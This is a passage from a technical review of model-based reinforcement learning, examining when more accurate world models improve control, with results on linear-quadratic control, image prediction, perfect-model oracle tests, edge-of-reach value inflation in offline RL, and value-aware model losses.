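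The agent in ALFWorld was a general-purpose Qwen model. For such models, Shao and colleagues report clear gains in mathematics from every reward except the random one, so the ALFWorld result does not simply repeat the mathematics result. Che and colleagues found a second case in a Qwen model that browses websites from screenshots. Coin-flip training raised the share of tasks it solved within 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%, or ten more tasks out of 201. They did not train a version of this model on true targets, so the experiment cannot show whether correct predictions would have helped more.

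Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several model families and routinely including random rewards as a control. Prediction training has not yet been compared with random rewards on a model such as Llama. If random rewards do not help a Llama agent but true observations do, correct prediction would account for much more of the improvement than it does on Qwen.

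## When does better prediction bring better control?

Better prediction often improves control. In one classical family of control problems, the loss in performance caused by a model's errors shrinks faster than the errors themselves. For agents that rely on camera images, training the world model to predict images usually works better than training it to predict only rewards. Whether better prediction helps depends largely on how accurate the model already is, how much of what it predicts matters for the task, and whether engineers measure its error under the conditions in which the agent will use it.

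### Small errors in linear systems

In a linear-quadratic problem, the dynamics are linear, as they nearly are for a pole close to upright, and the cost is a quadratic function of state and action. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied the simplest way to use an estimated model, which is to design the best controller as if the model were exact. They proved that if the estimates are within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the extra cost is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ cuts this bound to a quarter.

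Suppose the state is a single number that follows $s_{t+1} = g s_t + a_t$ plus noise, the true $g$ is 1, and each step costs $s^2 + a^2$. The best controller sets $a = -ks$ with a gain $k$ of 0.618. An engineer who overestimates $g$ gets a gain that is slightly too high:

| Estimated $g$ | Error | Gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.660 | 0.32% |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.703 | 1.3% |
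| 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.794 | 5.2% |

Each doubling of the error makes the extra cost about four times as large. This follows from smoothness in two places:

1. The gain depends smoothly on the model, so a small error in $g$ shifts the gain by a roughly proportional amount.
2. The real cost depends smoothly on the gain and is lowest at 0.618, so its slope there is zero. Near the minimum, the cost rises with the square of the distance from it.

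If the noise has a variance of 1, the extra cost in this example is exactly $2.618\,v\,(\hat k - 0.618)^2$, where $\hat k$ is the chosen gain and $v$ is the variance of the state under that gain. The loss does not change smoothly in the bridge example, because the agent must choose either the bridge or the road. A tiny change in the estimated probability of collapse can switch that choice and make the agent lose the full difference in reward.

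In the linear case, more data reduces the loss quickly. The estimation error generally falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples, so the loss falls in proportion to $1/N$. With 100 times as much data, the error drops to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth.

The result holds only if the model can match the real system exactly, and the three-parameter cart-pole model of Joseph and colleagues could not do that once there was wind. The error must also be small to begin with. For example, if the true $g$ is 2, deviations double at every step unless the controller acts. An engineer who estimates $g$ as 1.4 gets a gain of 0.986. Deviations then still grow by 1.4% per step, so the cost grows without limit.

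With a true $g$ of 1, the theorem covers only errors below 0.001, although the quadratic pattern in the example still holds at 0.2. For moderate errors, Mania and colleagues recommend a controller designed to tolerate a wrong model. Its guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but the guarantee covers larger errors.

### Predicting images or only rewards

In Lambert and colleagues' experiments, the networks received the cart's position and the pole's angle as numbers. An agent with a camera first has to extract such quantities from pixels, and learning to predict images can help with that.

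Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, compared five model designs on seven simulated control tasks, using the cross-entropy method as the planner for all of them. One design predicted only rewards. The other four also predicted images. These four differed in whether they computed the dynamics on images or on an internal representation, and in which of the two they used to predict the reward. For each task, the researchers pooled the data that all the designs had collected in earlier runs, about 1.25 million samples, and trained every design on the same pool. The maximum score is 1,000:

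| Task | Reward only | Four designs that predict images |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 216.8 | 281.7–502.6 |
| Walker, walk | 299.6 | 383.3–730.6 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 258.3 | 281.0–684.7 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 415.2 | 411.0–978.5 |
| Finger, spin an object | 171.1 | 148.0–373.1 |
| Reacher | 996.0 | 981.1–999.0 |
| Ball in cup | 985.1 | 910.3–996.0 |

The designs that predicted images won 20 of the 28 comparisons. Six of the eight losses came from the reacher and ball-in-a-cup tasks, where every design scored above 900 and there was little left to gain. The scores are the 90th percentile of 100 episodes, so they reflect each agent's good episodes better than its typical ones.

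Predicting images was not enough by itself. The design that computed dynamics on an internal representation but estimated the reward from the predicted image did only slightly better than the reward-only design on the cheetah and the cart-pole swing-up, and slightly worse on balancing.

Because these designs differ in more than their training targets, the researchers ran another experiment in which they kept one design fixed and changed only how much of the image the model had to predict. The model still saw the whole image. The more pixels the model had to predict, the higher the agent scored and the less experience it needed.

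They also made two of the designs less accurate by shrinking the networks to several sizes, and let each agent collect its own data. The table shows the correlation between the final score and each kind of prediction error. A negative value means that lower error went with a higher score.

| Task | Dynamics on images: image error | Dynamics on images: reward error | Dynamics on representation: image error | Dynamics on representation: reward error |
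|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | −0.96 | −0.09 | −0.92 | 0.17 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | −0.94 | −0.69 | −0.74 | 0.72 |
| Cart-pole, balance | −0.93 | −0.85 | −0.81 | 0.93 |
| Walker | −0.72 | 0.94 | −0.26 | −0.84 |
| Reacher | −0.36 | 0.63 | −0.88 | 0.25 |
| Finger | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Ball in cup | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.75 |

In 13 of the 14 cases, lower image error went with a higher score more consistently than lower reward error did. Image error tracked the score closely on the cheetah and both cart-pole tasks, but had almost no relation to it on the finger and ball-in-a-cup tasks. The ball-in-a-cup result is weak evidence, because all the networks scored about the same on that task.

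Each correlation covers only a few sizes of one design, and a smaller network may control worse for reasons unrelated to its images. The reward-error correlations look especially unstable. For the walker, the correlation is 0.94 with one design and −0.84 with the other.

### How exploration changes the comparison

Babaeizadeh and colleagues think exploration explains why an agent could score higher when its model predicts rewards less accurately. The model affects which data the agent collects to train the next version of the model. A model that predicts rewards accurately in familiar states, and low rewards everywhere else, can keep the agent in those states. An over-optimistic model may lead the agent to new states with higher rewards.

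Training every design on the same data removes this effect, and doing so changed the rankings. The design that computed dynamics on images and read the reward from its internal representation did poorly on the walker when it collected its own data, but scored highest of the five on the shared data. Almost every design did well on the reacher and the ball in a cup with shared data, although many had struggled to learn those tasks when they collected their own.

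Reward error also tracked control scores more closely when the five designs trained on shared data. Lower error went with a higher score on five of the seven tasks, and the correlation between error and score was −0.98 on the cheetah. The researchers conclude that without exploration, a model that fits the data better usually controls better. Balancing the cart-pole is a clear exception, with a correlation of 0.86. On that task, the reward-only design had one of the lower reward errors but scored 415, while the design with the second-highest error scored 978.

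The results show that exploration matters, but they don't show that optimism is the reason, which the researchers call speculation. They also offer a weaker interpretation, that fitting the current data well doesn't guarantee good exploration.

Prediction error can mislead when used to choose between agents that are still learning, because the more accurate model may have come from an agent that saw only a small, easy part of the environment. Comparing models on the same data avoids this problem, but the most accurate model on that data may not be the best one for an agent that has to explore.

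### What image reconstruction contributes

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran a related test on DreamerV3, which uses a policy trained on its world model's predictions instead of a planner. DreamerV3 compresses each image into an internal representation, from which it reconstructs the image and predicts rewards and values. All of these outputs normally shape the representation during training. The researchers retrained the agent on 14 varied tasks, stopping either the reconstruction or the reward and value predictions from shaping the representation. The agent's performance depended mainly on the training signal from reconstruction.

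*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the 2020 paper on the previous version of the agent, reports results by game for part of the same test. Stopping reward prediction from influencing the representation lowered the score on 22 Atari games, raised it on 15 and made no difference on 18. The representation therefore did not need the reward signal on most of the games, although the signal helped somewhat more often than it hurt. The paper suggests that a representation less tied to past rewards may generalize better to new situations.

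One likely reason is that images carry far more information than rewards. In the Minecraft task that Hafner and colleagues used, the agent receives at most 12 main rewards in an episode of up to 36,000 steps, plus tiny adjustments when it loses or regains health. It also receives an image of 12,288 numbers at every step. Even before finding any reward, the agent can learn from these images how the world looks and moves.

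The test compared reconstruction with reward and value signals, so it does not show that a model has to predict pixels. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes a variant of DreamerV3 that learns without reconstruction, as does LeWorldModel. Such models have to avoid discarding nearly everything in the image, which a network can do if its only goal is a predictable representation. Reconstruction prevents this because the model has to recreate the image's details from the representation.

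Image prediction also keeps details that the agent does not need, such as the unrelated background video in *Segment to Focus*. The control tasks above have plain backgrounds, so most of what changes in the image is the body the agent controls. Image prediction is therefore a good training signal when most of what moves is relevant to the task.

### Measuring error under realistic conditions

A useful model can look bad if engineers measure the wrong kind of error. In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) studied a simulated two-wheeled robot that follows a figure-eight path. The robot estimates its position from the turning of its wheels, and it corrects the drift in this estimate when it sees a known landmark. They compared six estimation methods under 24 sensing conditions, such as noisier measurements or periods with no visible landmarks.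 These methods are state estimators, which work out where the robot is now; they are not learned simulators, and no planner searches through them.

The researchers measured each method's position error in two ways. In one test, the method processed a recorded drive and received landmark readings as they arrived. In the other, it tracked the position for 20 steps, or two seconds, without landmarks. They then let each method steer the robot and measured how far the robot strayed from the path.

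| Offline test | Rank correlation with tracking error | Conditions where it picked the wrong method | Average extra tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With landmark corrections | 0.923 | 5 of 24 | 0.5 cm |
| 20 steps without corrections | 0.774 | 18 of 24 | 2.7 cm |

Picking one of the six methods at random would be wrong in 20 of 24 conditions on average, so the test without corrections was barely better than chance at finding the best one. Most of the methods it wrongly picked were still nearly as good as the best method, which strayed about 16 cm from the path under normal conditions. Both correlations also combine all the sensing conditions, and poor sensing increases position and tracking errors for every method. This raises the correlations even if the test can't tell good methods from bad ones.

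Predicting further ahead did little harm by itself. With corrections at every step, the correlation was 0.92 over 5 steps and 0.90 over 80. Without corrections, it fell from about 0.90 over 5 steps to 0.32 over 80, and choosing a method by the longer test gave the wrong one in all 24 conditions. An estimator that drifts over eight seconds may be adequate if the robot sees a landmark every second.

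The kind of error mattered too. The error in the robot's heading, measured with corrections, had a correlation of 0.881, but using it to choose a method gave the wrong one in 19 conditions.

Raghavan and Singh do not recommend short or corrected tests for every model. A planner that compares 80-step plans gets no corrections within a plan, so the long, uncorrected test would be the realistic one for it. The TwoRoom results fit this pattern, since one-step accuracy was associated with success only for nearby goals.

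### Large and small differences in accuracy

The comparison in *ε-WM* met several of these conditions. All eleven models learned from the same data, which included joint failures like those in the control task. The researchers measured prediction error over rollouts of up to 40 steps, which covered the planner's 30-step horizon. More accurate models tended to earn higher returns, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The most accurate model earned a return of 93.1, 13.8 more than the runner-up.

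Much of this correlation comes from the most and least accurate models. The two most accurate were among the top three in return, and the two least accurate were among the bottom three. The other seven had similar errors, between 0.192 and 0.212 on a normalized scale, but their returns ranged from about −12 to 79. Among these seven, MOLe (error 0.204) had the second-highest return of all eleven models, and MTS3 (error 0.208) had the lowest.

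A large improvement in accuracy is thus a better reason than a small one to expect higher reward. The returns are uncertain, and the top model's lead was statistically clear against only four of the ten other models.

### Predicting a Rubik's cube

The Rubik's cube is a favourable case for prediction training. Its moves always have the same effect, and it has no irrelevant background to predict, since any square may matter to the solution. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) found large benefits from prediction training on the cube.

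They trained networks to read a scrambled cube and write out the moves that solve it. Some networks learned only from optimal solutions. Others also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either in an earlier stage of training on random moves or at the same time as they learned to solve the cube. All of them then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded only solved cubes. On the standard 3×3×3 cube, they solved these shares of the test scrambles:

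| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| Prediction first, then solutions | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| Prediction and solutions together | 25.7% | 29.6% |

Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the first row differs from the others by many times the variation between runs. Extra practice data cannot explain the result in the last row, because those networks were trained on the same cubes and solutions as the networks in the first row. The only addition was information about what each move does to the cube.

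The networks also used this information. Gupta and colleagues replaced a network's internal representation of the current cube with that of a different cube, then checked whether its next move suited the new one. It did so more often in networks that had learned to predict. In ALFWorld, by contrast, Che and colleagues found that prediction training kept most of its benefit when the targets were wrong. The cube study did not train networks on wrong targets, so some of the benefit it found could also have come from something other than correct predictions.

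To test whether better predictions led to larger gains from reinforcement learning, researchers trained 41 networks for each of two cube sizes, varying only the amount of prediction training. They measured how accurately a linear readout could recover the cube's colours from each network's internal representation. The correlation between this accuracy and the gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80 on the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 on the 3×3×3.

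The correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when they left out the seven networks with the least accurate representations. They had a reason to do this on the small cube, because these networks solved almost nothing there and reinforcement learning had few successes to reward. But they chose the cut-off after seeing the results, so the figures for all 41 networks are safer to rely on.

In that experiment, prediction training used separate data, so it took nothing away from learning to solve the cube. When the two shared a fixed amount of data, the best split in the longest training runs gave only about an eighth of it to prediction. Giving prediction a larger share lowered the fraction of cubes the networks solved, because it left them too few solutions to learn from.

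## What happens when the learned model is replaced by a perfect one?

In a simulated task, researchers can replace the learned world model with the simulator itself, an oracle that makes no errors. This tests whether model error is all that keeps an agent from the best attainable performance. In several experiments, the oracle helped only a little, and it made the performance of one family of methods collapse.

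The simulator can also serve as a baseline for learned models, as in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan, 2021), which compared planning with various learned models to planning with the simulator. But the score achieved with the simulator still depends on the planner. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each state offers ten actions. One leads onward and nine lead to a dead end worth nothing. A planner that samples 1,000 random sequences of three actions, and scores them with a perfect model and a perfect value function, has a 63% chance of finding one that avoids the dead end. For sequences of ten actions, the chance is one in ten million. A planner that looked only one step ahead with the same value function would almost always avoid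 the dead end.

### Small gains from a perfect model

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the oracle test on agents that use a model to improve their value estimates. They extended the work in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024). Their main agent was soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free method that trains a policy and a value function together. Value expansion adds a rollout of $H$ steps to it. Apart from a bonus that SAC gives for varied behaviour, the estimate is

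$$Q^H(s,a) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

A longer rollout relies more on predicted rewards and less on the learned value $V$ at the end, so longer rollouts should be better with a perfect model.

The researchers tested rollout horizons from 0 steps (plain SAC) to 30 on five tasks, ranging from an inverted pendulum to the half-cheetah, with nine runs per setting. When the rollouts were used to train the value function, the perfect model raised final performance by at most about 20% over both plain SAC and the learned model. Horizons beyond about five steps brought no further gain. The 2023 version, which did not pool results across tasks, found no clear advantage for the perfect model.

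The other use of the rollouts was to train the policy directly, by computing how each action affects the whole predicted sequence. Here the oracle did not improve final performance, and agents with the learned model learned slightly faster. Long rollouts made training unstable. On the half-cheetah, the gradients exploded with rollouts of three or more steps when using the oracle, but only with 20 or more when using the learned model. On four miniature Atari games, a different agent gained nothing from value expansion even with the oracle.

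Palenicek and colleagues looked for the cause. Longer rollouts made the value estimates much noisier, but removing the noise did not change the pattern, and neither did changing the discount factor on the pendulum. The average estimate was nearly the same at every horizon, which suggests that the value function already predicted returns well and left little for exact rollouts to correct. A model-free method that reuses stretches of recorded experience did about as well as the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster.

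The learned models in these experiments were already fairly accurate, so the results show how much it helps to remove the remaining errors. Palenicek and colleagues note that a poor model can still do harm. They also left out methods that treat predicted transitions as real experience, because they thought it obvious that a perfect model would help those. Two other groups tested such methods and found that a perfect model often doesn't help them.

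### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything in the real environment. Model-based methods for this setting share a basic procedure:

1. Train several models on the recordings.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy act in the models for a few steps, often between one and five.
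3. Train the value function and the policy on these predicted transitions, mixed with the recorded ones, and repeat from step 2.

Rollouts are short so that prediction errors do not build up. To discourage model exploitation, most methods also penalise uncertainty, for instance by replacing the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ measures how unsure the models are, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The MOPO method uses the largest spread that any of the models predicts, while MOReL uses the largest disagreement between any two models. Both measures tend to be high in states outside the recorded data, so the penalty steers the policy back towards that data.

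Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned models with the true dynamics and kept everything else the same. The true dynamics have no uncertainty, so the penalties are all zero and the methods become identical. The table compares this shared procedure with MOBILE, a leading penalty-based method. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" recordings come from the course of its training, and "medium-expert" recordings include some from an expert.

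| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, true dynamics | Repaired method, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
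| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, the score fell by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets. The swap removed the penalty as well as the model error. The collapse came from a fault in the basic procedure that the penalty had masked, not from accurate predictions alone.

### How short rollouts inflate values

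The fault comes from cutting the rollouts short. For example, an agent in a chain of three states, A, B and C, can stay where it is or move one step along the chain. Staying at A earns 1 per step and everything else earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at A forever is worth 10. The recordings contain only A, and rollouts last two steps.

A rollout can reach B after one step and C after two, but then it ends. The training data therefore include moves from A and B, but never from C. The Bellman update for B uses the value of C, but no update ever corrects that value. Sims and colleagues call C an edge-of-reach state, a state that a rollout can reach only at its last step, whatever the policy.

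Suppose the value network happens to start with an estimate of 20 for C, whose true value is 0. The error spreads as follows:

1. Moving from B to C appears to be worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.
2. Moving from A to B then appears to be worth 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.
3. This is more than the 10 for staying at A, so the policy heads for C and earns nothing.

An agent with full-length rollouts would continue from C, find no reward there, and lower the estimate. With two-step rollouts, the error remains even though every prediction is correct.

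The error can also grow. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so raising its estimate for B tends to raise its estimate for C too. If C's estimate stays 1.2 times as high as B's, each update multiplies B's estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so both estimates grow by 8% per update without limit.

In experiments by Sims and colleagues, value estimates on a walker dataset exceeded $10^{10}$. Model exploitation cannot explain this, because with a discount factor of 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The models predicted rewards below 10, close to the true ones.

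The researchers confirmed the mechanism with an agent that moves around a plane. The agent had perfect dynamics, but its rollouts lasted 10 steps and a full episode lasted 30. Its value estimates exploded, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Inserting the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone solved the problem, although these made up only 0.4% of the states in training.

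### Pessimistic values or longer rollouts

The correct values are not available in practice, so Sims and colleagues proposed a substitute called RAVL. It trains several value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s',\pi(s'))$$

The value functions agree where they had training data and disagree elsewhere, so taking their minimum barely changes the values of ordinary states but lowers those of edge-of-reach states. In the table above, the repaired method scores at least 76 on every dataset when it uses the true dynamics, and it roughly matches the best earlier methods when it uses learned models.

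Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties had worked mainly by accident, because models tend to be uncertain in the same remote regions where edge-of-reach states lie. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions was 0.27 to 0.49, which is suggestive evidence but means the two overlap only in part.

Longer rollouts are another way to address this problem, because they give less weight to the value at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, that value has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and less than 0.01 after 500. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* builds on the analysis by Sims and colleagues. Its method uses no penalty and stops a rollout only when the predictions of its 100 models differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Many rollouts last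 hundreds of steps as a result.

On twelve locomotion datasets, this method scored 80.1 on average. Stopping rollouts at the 99th percentile of disagreement lowered the score to 45.1, and stopping them at the 90th lowered it to 22.5. The shorter rollouts produced severely inflated values, even though they should have contained less accumulated model error. Adding a mild penalty to the long rollouts made no difference on average, and a strong one lowered the score to 57.4. Some datasets did need a penalty, which raised the score on one set of hopper recordings from 54.2 to 105.8.

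### Agents that keep collecting data

An agent that can act in the real environment has a chance to correct inflated values, but similar problems still occur. Chang and colleagues compared two agents of similar design. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead and uses a value function beyond that. MR.Q learns a model only to improve its internal representation and acts without planning. Planning improved TD-MPC2's score on 11 of 12 standard control tasks, but adding the same planner to MR.Q lowered its score on all 12. Model accuracy did not explain the difference. On a task where a one-legged robot must stand, the error of MR.Q's model was less than an eighth that of TD-MPC2's, though each error was measured in the agent's own representation.

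The researchers traced the harm to the value function. The planner chose the actions in the training data, but the updates used the value of the actions that the policy would have chosen. The data covered those actions poorly, so the value function overestimated their value. The remedy was again to take the minimum of ten value functions, in both training and planning. On one group of tasks, adding the planner alone lowered plain MR.Q's score from 1.46 to 0.67, while adding it with the remedy and a few smaller changes raised the score to 1.54. On the 12-task benchmark, however, the planner with these changes still scored slightly below plain MR.Q, at 0.81 against 0.84.

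Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, studied MBPO, which trains SAC mostly on predicted transitions. MBPO does well on the OpenAI Gym tasks that made it popular, but on six of 15 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine, it never improved on a random policy. Replacing the learned model with a perfect one fixed some of these failures. Yet in four of the six tasks where they tried this, MBPO still didn't consistently learn faster than plain SAC.

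The researchers first concluded that the problem was fundamental. A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), they traced much of it to how MBPO trains its model. The network predicts the next state and the reward together, and in these tasks the two have very different scales. The reward contributed too little to the loss, so the network predicted rewards near zero and the value estimates became too low. The network also predicted the next state as a change from the current one, which made its predictions more uncertain than if it had predicted the next state directly.

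Fixing both faults let MBPO outperform SAC on five of seven tasks where it had failed completely. Fixing only one was not enough. Two variants of MBPO that use uncertainty to filter or penalise predictions also failed on the one task where they were tested, until they received the same two fixes. The learned model largely caused these failures, even though the oracle test had seemed to suggest another cause. If an oracle fails to beat a model-free agent, the procedure has a problem, but the learned model may have a separate one.

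### How much of the mismatch comes from the learning procedure?

Poor control despite accurate predictions can have two causes. The model may be wrong in the few places that matter for the decision, or the learning procedure may be unable to use a correct model. Only the first is objective mismatch in the original sense, but either can weaken the link between accuracy and reward.

The scores that Sims and colleagues report on their nine datasets allow a rough comparison between repairing the procedure and perfecting the model. With the true dynamics, the basic procedure scores 38.5 on average and the repaired one 96.0, a gain of more than 57 points. The repaired procedure already scores 93.8 with learned models, so perfecting the model adds only about 2 points. However, these learned models were highly accurate over short rollouts, so the comparison provides little evidence about tasks that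 are hard to model.

This kind of overestimation cannot occur in agents that plan without a learned value function. In the windy cart-pole task of Joseph and colleagues, the model accounted for the whole gap between planning with the true dynamics and planning with the most likely simple model. The model also accounted for the whole drop in reward when Lambert and colleagues deliberately made a cart-pole model worse. The correlations Lambert and colleagues report are harder to interpret because the planner's random search also affects the reward.

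The learned model also caused planning to fail in tests of MuZero, a game-playing system. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) replaced MuZero's value estimates with random rollouts, which made the search depend more on the model, and removed the learned policy that normally suggests which moves to try. Search with MuZero's model then failed completely in a lunar-landing task and in the Atari game Breakout. When the search used the true dynamics instead, enlarging it quickly made up for the missing policy.

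In normal use, the learned policy keeps MuZero's search close to familiar moves, so greater accuracy may matter less. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a version of MuZero that also predicts observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved much the same.

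## Does training the model for the task close the gap?

Training a world model for its task narrows the gap between prediction and control but has not closed it. Models trained only on task losses have often done worse than models trained only to maximize likelihood, partly because the agent's value estimates are poor early in training. The most successful agents now use models trained on both prediction and task signals.

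### Four families of remedies

Wei and colleagues sort the methods in their survey into four families:

- Distribution Correction gives more weight to the recorded transitions that matter most for the current policy, or corrects estimates of return for the difference between imagined and real rollouts.
- Control-As-Inference assumes that the agent succeeded and infers which behaviour would make that likely. This gives the model and the policy a shared objective.
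- Value-Equivalence trains the model to predict states that have the right value, even if they differ from the real ones.
- Differentiable Planning treats the planner as part of the network, so that training can adjust the model's weights according to how well the resulting decisions turn out.

Value-Equivalence has the most papers. Differentiable Planning is the most direct approach, and according to the survey, the 2013 method of Joseph and colleagues is an early example. Nikishin and colleagues' tiny cart-pole model, which predicted badly but earned the maximum return, is also in this family. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) extends their method to teams of agents that exchange messages.

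### Penalising errors in value

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called likelihood "an overkill" because it ignores what the agent will do with the model. Their alternative compares the values of the real and predicted next states. If $p$ is the real distribution over next states and $\hat p$ is the model's, the loss for one state and action is

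$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim \hat p}[V(\hat s)]\,\Big|^2$$

Nobody knows the real average, so training uses the value of the recorded next state instead.

In the bridge example, a crossing is actually worth 4 on average. Model A predicts 6, for a loss of 4, and Model B predicts 0, for a loss of 16. Model A also has the lower value-aware loss, even though planning with Model B earns more. The loss measures the error in the bridge's value but leaves out the value of the road, so it doesn't separate errors that change the decision from those that don't.

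The loss does solve the problem of the flickering sign. Whether the sign is lit has no effect on value, so learning its pattern doesn't reduce the loss. A model too small to learn both the pattern and the risk of collapse would learn the risk, and the agent would take the road.

A good likelihood limits the error in the predicted values, but the limit can be far above the actual error. If no value exceeds $V_{\max}$ in size, the error in the average next-state value is at most $V_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the real and predicted outcomes. For Model A this limit is 2.4, close to the actual error of 2. If the model also has to predict whether the sign is lit, the limit rises to 12 while the actual error remains 2.

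The loss needs a value function, which the agent is still learning. The 2017 version therefore uses whichever function in a chosen class gives the model the largest error. In a small test problem with a low-resolution model, this gave better value estimates and higher returns than training by likelihood. But finding that function is hard when the class consists of neural networks. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the class contains all functions up to a certain steepness, the loss measures how far the predicted distribution is from the real one. It is then close to an ordinary prediction loss, except that it accounts for distances between states.

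*Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) replaces the worst case with the agent's latest estimate of the value function. The agent fits the model using this estimate, updates the estimate using the model, and repeats. The paper proves limits on the resulting errors but includes no experiments with neural networks.

### Why the theory failed in practice

*Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods* (Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues, 2020) tested the iterative loss on continuous control tasks, using agents that learn a policy and a value function together. Maximum likelihood often performed better and needed less computation.

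One reason is that the loss provides no information where the value function is flat. Farahmand gives the extreme case of a constant value function, for which the loss is zero whatever the model predicts. This is harmless if the true values are constant. But a new agent that has not yet found any reward may assign almost the same value to every state, which leaves its model with almost nothing to learn from.

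In their 2022 work on weighting errors by the slope of the value function, Voelcker and colleagues identified two further problems. A poorly trained model may predict states far from any the agent has visited. The value function is meaningless there, but if it happens to give the right number, the loss is low. Many states can also share the same value, so a model can settle on a wrong state that has the right value. When the value function then changes, training may fail to improve the prediction.

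Their remedy measures the slope of the value function only at recorded next states. For a model that predicts a single next state $f(s,a)$, the loss is

$$\sum_i\sum_d \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_d}(s'_i)\right)^2\big(f_d(s_i,a_i)-s'_{i,d}\big)^2$$

where $d$ runs over the numbers that describe the state. Squaring each term separately prevents errors from cancelling. If the value rises equally steeply in two directions, errors of +5 and −5 leave the estimated value unchanged, but this loss still penalises both. It ignores an error only in a direction where the value function is exactly flat.

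One comparison of the losses used a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. With a linear model, the original value-aware loss gave the lowest error in value, and the slope-weighted loss beat squared error. With a neural network, the original loss diverged, while the slope-weighted loss and squared error performed about equally. The slope-weighted loss had a clear advantage mainly with small networks or many irrelevant inputs, as in the Hopper experiments.

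Wei and colleagues describe a related method that aims to predict the policy's gradient correctly. Its results were similar. It beat likelihood training in a linear problem with irrelevant inputs, but only matched it on simulated robots, with or without such inputs.

Reweighting cannot teach a model about something that never appears in its data. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) makes this point about world models written as code, which may lack an entire rule of the environment. If every recorded crossing of the bridge had succeeded, both a value-aware loss and maximum likelihood would favour a model in which the bridge never collapses.

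### One objective for the model and the policy

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues took the Control-As-Inference route. They derived a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of the real expected return, and trained both the model and the policy to raise it. For a single decision with a positive reward $R$, the derivation takes two steps:

1. The real expected reward equals an average over the model's outcomes, if each outcome counts in proportion to how much more likely it is in reality than in the model: $\mathbb{E}_{p}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[\tfrac{p}{\hat p}R\big]$.
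2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\log\mathbb{E}_p[R]\ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[\log R+\log\tfrac{p}{\hat p}\big]$.

For a whole episode the bound becomes

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t\Big]$$

with the altered reward

$$\tilde r=(1-\gamma)\log r+\log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat p(s'\mid s,a)}-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

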